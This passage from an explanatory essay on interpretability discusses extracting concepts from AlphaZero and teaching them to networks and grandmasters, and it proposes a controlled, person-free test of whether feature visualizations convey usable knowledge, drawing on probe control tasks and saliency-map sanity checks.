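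This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate directions. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20 percent rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't show how many candidates failed because their examples taught the student nothing.

The filter tests for usable knowledge without a human reader, and its control makes it more informative than most of the distillation experiments. Both copies of the student learned from the teacher's outputs, so those outputs alone can't explain the difference between them. In the subliminal learning experiment, a student that shared its teacher's starting weights learned about digits from noise. An early version of AlphaZero is similarly related to the finished one, but this was true of both copies, so that relationship alone can't explain the difference either.

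The choice of positions differed, but that choice depended on more than v. The examples may have been better training material than random positions. Students trained on them also improved more on random test positions, which suggests that part of the benefit had little to do with the concept. A stricter control would select the examples with a random direction instead of v, and Schut and colleagues write that this would produce no improvement. They did not test whether an unrelated chess network could learn from the same examples.

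### Measuring whether a concept is new

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. In the 16,384-neuron layer, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones, so the difference arose inside the network.

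They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from k of the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If the human directions leave 30 percent of v unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 20 percent, the novelty is 0.1 for a v of length 1. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would have survived both filters.

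This measures what happens in games rather than what people know, and a grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. Both sets of directions also come from AlphaZero's activations, so neither would include a human idea that AlphaZero never learned to represent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested some of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

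| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop farther forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance meant White could later give up the queen and come out ahead, where otherwise White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas in another puzzle "not natural".

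The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is weaker than the evidence for the student networks, because no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than reported.

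The study is also only a partial answer to Filan. The concepts came from AlphaZero's internals, which determined the positions the grandmasters saw, but the grandmasters learned by looking at its moves, as Go players had been doing for years. To find out whether choosing positions this way mattered, someone could teach a second group with positions chosen only because AlphaZero's moves surprised strong players.

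### Example positions and feature visualizations

Like feature visualizations, AlphaZero's example positions represent directions in a network. But a program selected them from existing positions instead of optimizing them, so they are closer to natural examples and need no prior to make them look like chess. Activation maximization would be awkward for chess because positions are discrete, like protein sequences, and many arrangements of pieces could never arise in a game.

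An example position only has to score higher along AlphaZero's preferred line of play than along a worse one, at several successive steps, so the comparison uses positions that AlphaZero's search considers. Unlike feature visualizations, these positions don't have to be extreme.

Each position also comes with a move that anyone can check by playing on with a strong chess program. A picture of a channel in the middle of GoogLeNet can't be checked this way. Someone can measure whether the picture activates the channel, but nothing outside the network determines what the right response is.

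The student networks and the grandmasters had no description of what they were learning. The researchers wrote descriptions afterward and warned that these might not capture the concepts fully. They found it hard to say exactly what even the bishop puzzle and a second example had in common. They also built a graph linking the new concepts to ones people have already named, such as control of space. The links reflect how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. This graph is a step toward what Byrnes wanted, but it does not establish which concept causes which.

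### From games to science

Chess suits this kind of work because AlphaZero trained on the complete rules of the game. A network trained on scientific data learns only from measurements, and what it learns may be false. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the record of such work in science mixed and argues that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*".

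Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reason that a network that outperforms every tool people have designed for a scientific problem probably represents something people don't yet know. In their small arithmetic example, a network learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only after studying the network's internals. Sharkey and colleagues think microscope AI could help extract useful scientific insights, but they judge that the field is still far from most of its goals. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ones that don't look inside a network, a comparison missing from the grandmaster study.

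Pleiades is a network with 7 billion weights. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, it was trained on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. Some of that DNA came from loose fragments circulating in blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the model detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples mainly by using the lengths of the fragments. The researchers then went further than the chess study by building a much simpler classifier around fragment length and testing it on a separate group of patients, where it generalized better than the kinds of biomarker that earlier studies had reported. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes this as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

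The second group of patients matters because it tests a claim about the disease, not only about Pleiades. If Pleiades had relied on a quirk of the first set of samples, such as how a laboratory had stored them, the simple classifier would probably have failed on the second. People interpreted the model's internals, but the classifier can use the finding without those people or Pleiades.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports a similar extraction from scGPT, a foundation model of biological cells. The researchers found a structure in its activations that corresponds to the development of blood cells, and turned it into a separate algorithm that competes with existing methods. To their knowledge, no one had extracted a competitive algorithm from a foundation model this way before.

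## How to test for use without a person

Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's concepts by teaching them to another network, with random positions for comparison. Researchers could test feature visualizations in a similar way, by giving a program the pictures of a unit and measuring how much better it then predicts the unit's activations on new photographs. The result would help settle the dispute only if no person interpreted the pictures along the way and the improvement came from the pictures.

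### Where a person can come in

People can influence such a test at four points: tuning the prior, choosing which pictures to keep, reading them, and judging the result.

Nguyen and colleagues tuned their generator method by keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. A program can instead try a fixed list of settings on a separate group of units and keep the one that helps the machine reader most, much as Yin and colleagues chose settings by the accuracy of a student network. The list should include a version with no prior, since the usual priors suit human viewers.

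Researchers should pick the units at random to prevent cherry-picking, and test with every picture, including blank ones. They can still leave out units that have nothing to predict, provided they write down the rule beforehand. In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues left out units whose activations varied by less than 10⁻⁸ across the ImageNet training photographs.

The reader is a program with fixed weights that receives no captions or class names. It may still have been trained on human judgments, as the similarity measure DreamSim was, so at least one reader should be trained on images alone, like DINOv3.

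Software records the unit's activations on the new photographs before it makes any pictures. For the final judgment, a formula compares the predictions with those records, and the researchers decide in advance how large a difference will count. The program's output is always the probability of a high activation, so nobody has to know what any picture shows to interpret the output. This answers the objection that the program's designers read the picture when they decide what its output means.

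### Measuring the gain

Researchers who study explanations use a similar measure called simulatability. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) describes it as the difference between how well someone predicts a model's answers with an explanation and without one. People originally made the predictions, but later studies often used trained models. A predicting model may bypass the explanation, as the title of a recent paper suggests, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026). A good score with the explanation means little if the predicting model could have answered without it.

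For a feature visualization, let Z be a new photograph, X the unit's pictures, and Y whether the photograph is in the top half of the unit's activations. The gain is the usable information that the pictures add to the photograph:

gain = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

Both terms are average losses, as before. Both include the photograph because it can reveal part of the answer, as it did for people in the study with partly covered photographs.

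The reader judges one photograph at a time and gets no weakly activating references, so it can't succeed by elimination. The photographs cover the unit's whole range of activation, since success with photographs at the extremes may not carry over to others.

### Lessons from probes and saliency maps

Researchers have faced the same problem with probes, which are small programs trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a probe might use a language model's activations to predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the activations may contain that information in a usable form, or the probe may just have learned the task from its training examples.

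In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. They also gave every distinct word a random tag from the same list of 45 parts of speech and trained probes to predict those tags. A probe can predict the random tags only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

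| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a middle layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a middle layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest could memorize almost anything, so its success is the weakest evidence about the activations. A program that reads feature visualizations should likewise have very few adjustable parameters.

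But selectivity, the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and a random one, can mislead. In one experiment in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5 percent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but another experiment suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether success on a random task always comes from the probe. Reporting every score is therefore safer than reporting only the difference.

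A control also has to be designed for the shortcut it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls.

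Saliency maps mark the pixels that mattered to a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but can't use to classify new images. Maps based on the plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized, so they could not have depended on what the network had learned. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

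Looking at the maps was a poor way to notice this. With another method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative. Likewise, feature visualizations that change when the weights change depend on the network, but they may still be of no use to a reader.

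### The controls

The reader must not have access to the source network once the pictures have been made. Otherwise it could run a picture through the network, find the unit that responds most strongly, and look up that unit's activation on the new photograph. It would be right almost every time, but it would have used the picture only to identify the unit.

Replacing the feature visualizations with the same number of natural examples shows whether the reader can do the task at all. If it fails with those too, its failure with feature visualizations is weak evidence against the visualizations. The natural examples must be photographs from outside the test set.

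Swapping pictures between units rules out a general resemblance as the reason they help. A photograph full of texture may look a little like any feature visualization and also activate many units. If so, any unit's pictures would help. The swaps should be both between layers and within a layer, because pictures can show which layer a unit is in without showing anything else about it.

A program can make pictures of the units in an untrained network and test whether the pictures help predict how those units respond. Any gain shows how much a picture can convey about a unit that has learned nothing. A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter comparison because it has been trained but has learned no useful connection between photographs and classes.

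If a program trained on different data from the source network can use the pictures, then using them doesn't require the same training. Running the prior alone, with no unit to maximize, shows what the prior contributes.

The program should refit the reader's few adjustable numbers for each kind of picture. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the numbers suited a different kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does something similar by training a separate model for each kind of explanation and scoring them all on the same test set.

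Researchers also need to know that the test can detect bad pictures. A network modified by Geirhos and colleagues can be used to check this. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that gave each class output the visualization of a different class, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. On those outputs, a sound test should find that a unit's own pictures are no better than swapped ones.

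### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A program picks 20 units at random from each of ten layers of an ImageNet classifier, 200 in total, and makes ten pictures of each unit. It also records each unit's activation on 500 new photographs and marks the half with the highest activations as "high" for that unit. It records activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so that few photographs tie.

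The reader is a frozen image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. For each photograph, s is its average similarity to the unit's ten pictures, and c is its contrast. The reader's probability that the activation is high is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + βc + γ))

The program fits α, β and γ on half of the units, scores the reader on the other half, and then swaps the halves. In the condition without pictures, α is zero.

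Suppose the fitted values are 5, 0.5 and −1. For a photograph with s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the sum in the exponent is 1.1 and p is 0.75. The loss is 0.42 bits if the activation is high and 2 bits if it isn't.

Over all 100,000 predictions, the average loss is 0.98 bits without pictures and 0.86 bits with them, a gain of 0.12 bits. That is like going from 58 percent to 72 percent accuracy, with confidence equal to accuracy in both cases. The table shows the gain in every condition.

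| What the reader receives | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| The unit's own visualizations | 0.12 |
| Ten natural examples | 0.20 |
| Visualizations of a unit in another layer | 0.01 |
| Visualizations of another unit in the same layer | 0.03 |
| Pictures from the prior alone | 0.00 |
| Own visualizations, for units of an untrained network | 0.04 |
| Own visualizations, for units of a network trained on shuffled labels | 0.05 |
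| Own visualizations, with a reader trained on different data | 0.10 |
| Own visualizations, with the source network available | 0.95 |

A unit's own pictures improve predictions by 0.09 bits more than pictures from another unit in its layer, so most of the gain depends on the particular unit. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the program uses a sample size of 200 units rather than 100,000 predictions, because all 500 predictions for a unit rely on the same ten pictures. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 bits across units, its standard error is 0.20/√200, or about 0.014 bits, and the difference is more than six times that.

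The comparison with the other two networks is rougher, because their units may be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the pictures. Still, the gain was 0.12 for the classifier and 0.04 and 0.05 for the other two, which suggests that more than half of the classifier's gain reflects what it learned from correctly labeled photographs. Natural examples remain better, but this isn't evidence against stored knowledge, because a picture can contain useful information even if it contains less than ten photographs do.

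### What different scores would mean

The next table, also invented, compares this result with three others and adds a group of people who do the same task with the same pictures.

| Condition | Pictures store knowledge | Pictures depend on a viewer | Knowledge comes from the prior | Knowledge comes from the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own visualizations | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Natural examples | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
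| Prior alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Reader trained on different data | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If a program scores low with the pictures, they might depend on a human viewer, or they might be useless to everyone. To support the first explanation, the test must also show that people succeed with the same pictures and that the program succeeds with natural examples. Even then, the failure of two programs can't prove that every program would fail. But one clear success would refute the claim that only people can use the pictures.

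A prior that is the same for every unit can't by itself distinguish one unit from another. The prior-alone score could reach 0.11 only if the prior used information about the particular unit, as VITAL's does. For a unit inside the network, Görgün and colleagues match the picture to patches of real photographs that strongly activate the unit. One could run this prior alone by matching the picture to the same patches through an untrained network.

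Running the prior alone would miss some of what a generator adds. One generator drew butterflies for the papillon class only after receiving the class name, so random images from it would not have revealed the problem. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a prior that uses no photographs.

If the program gains 0.12 bits but another program trained on different data gains almost nothing, the picture probably points to something the first program had already learned. This could happen if the first program and the source network had both trained on ImageNet. The picture would still help identify the unit, but most of the knowledge would be in the program.

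If the pictures help equally with trained and untrained networks, they contain information about the units, but the test gives no evidence that any of it came from training.

### Parts of the test that researchers have run

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a program with an older measure of image similarity to answer the questions that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had given to crowdworkers. The 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to the full test because its program used feature visualizations. However, the program chose only between extreme photographs, could succeed by elimination and kept settings that had been fitted to natural examples.

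The researchers also tried two older similarity measures as readers, this time with natural examples. All three gave similar results for whole networks, but the older ones matched people's judgments much less closely for individual units. The choice of reader could therefore distort a test that compares units.

The same study also tested an untrained ResNet-50, again with natural examples. It scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to color. If the same is true of feature visualizations, some of the gain in a full test would come from color alone. Testing a second reader that receives only the average color of each picture would show how much.

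*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) made optimized images from an untrained vision transformer to confirm that the patterns in its other images came from learning. It presents the images for readers to compare by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues found that kind of comparison unreliable.

The most thorough comparison of trained and untrained networks concerns language models. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, and a program measured how well the descriptions helped identify the words that activated it. In many cases, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained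 models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise instead of words, the scores fell close to chance.

Equal scores did not mean the features were equally interesting. In the random copies, features tended to respond to one or a few word fragments, while in the trained models they became less tied to single fragments in later layers. A test of feature visualizations could have the same problem, because predictions about a simple color detector can score as many bits as predictions about a dog detector. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are and routinely comparing trained networks with random ones.

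None of these studies combined all four of a program as reader, feature visualizations, swapped pictures and an untrained network. The amount of computing needed is unlikely to be what prevents such a test. Making the 2,000 pictures in the example, at 2,560 steps each, would take about 5.1 million runs through the network, roughly as many as in four passes through ImageNet's training photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues used 100 such passes to train a single ResNet-50.
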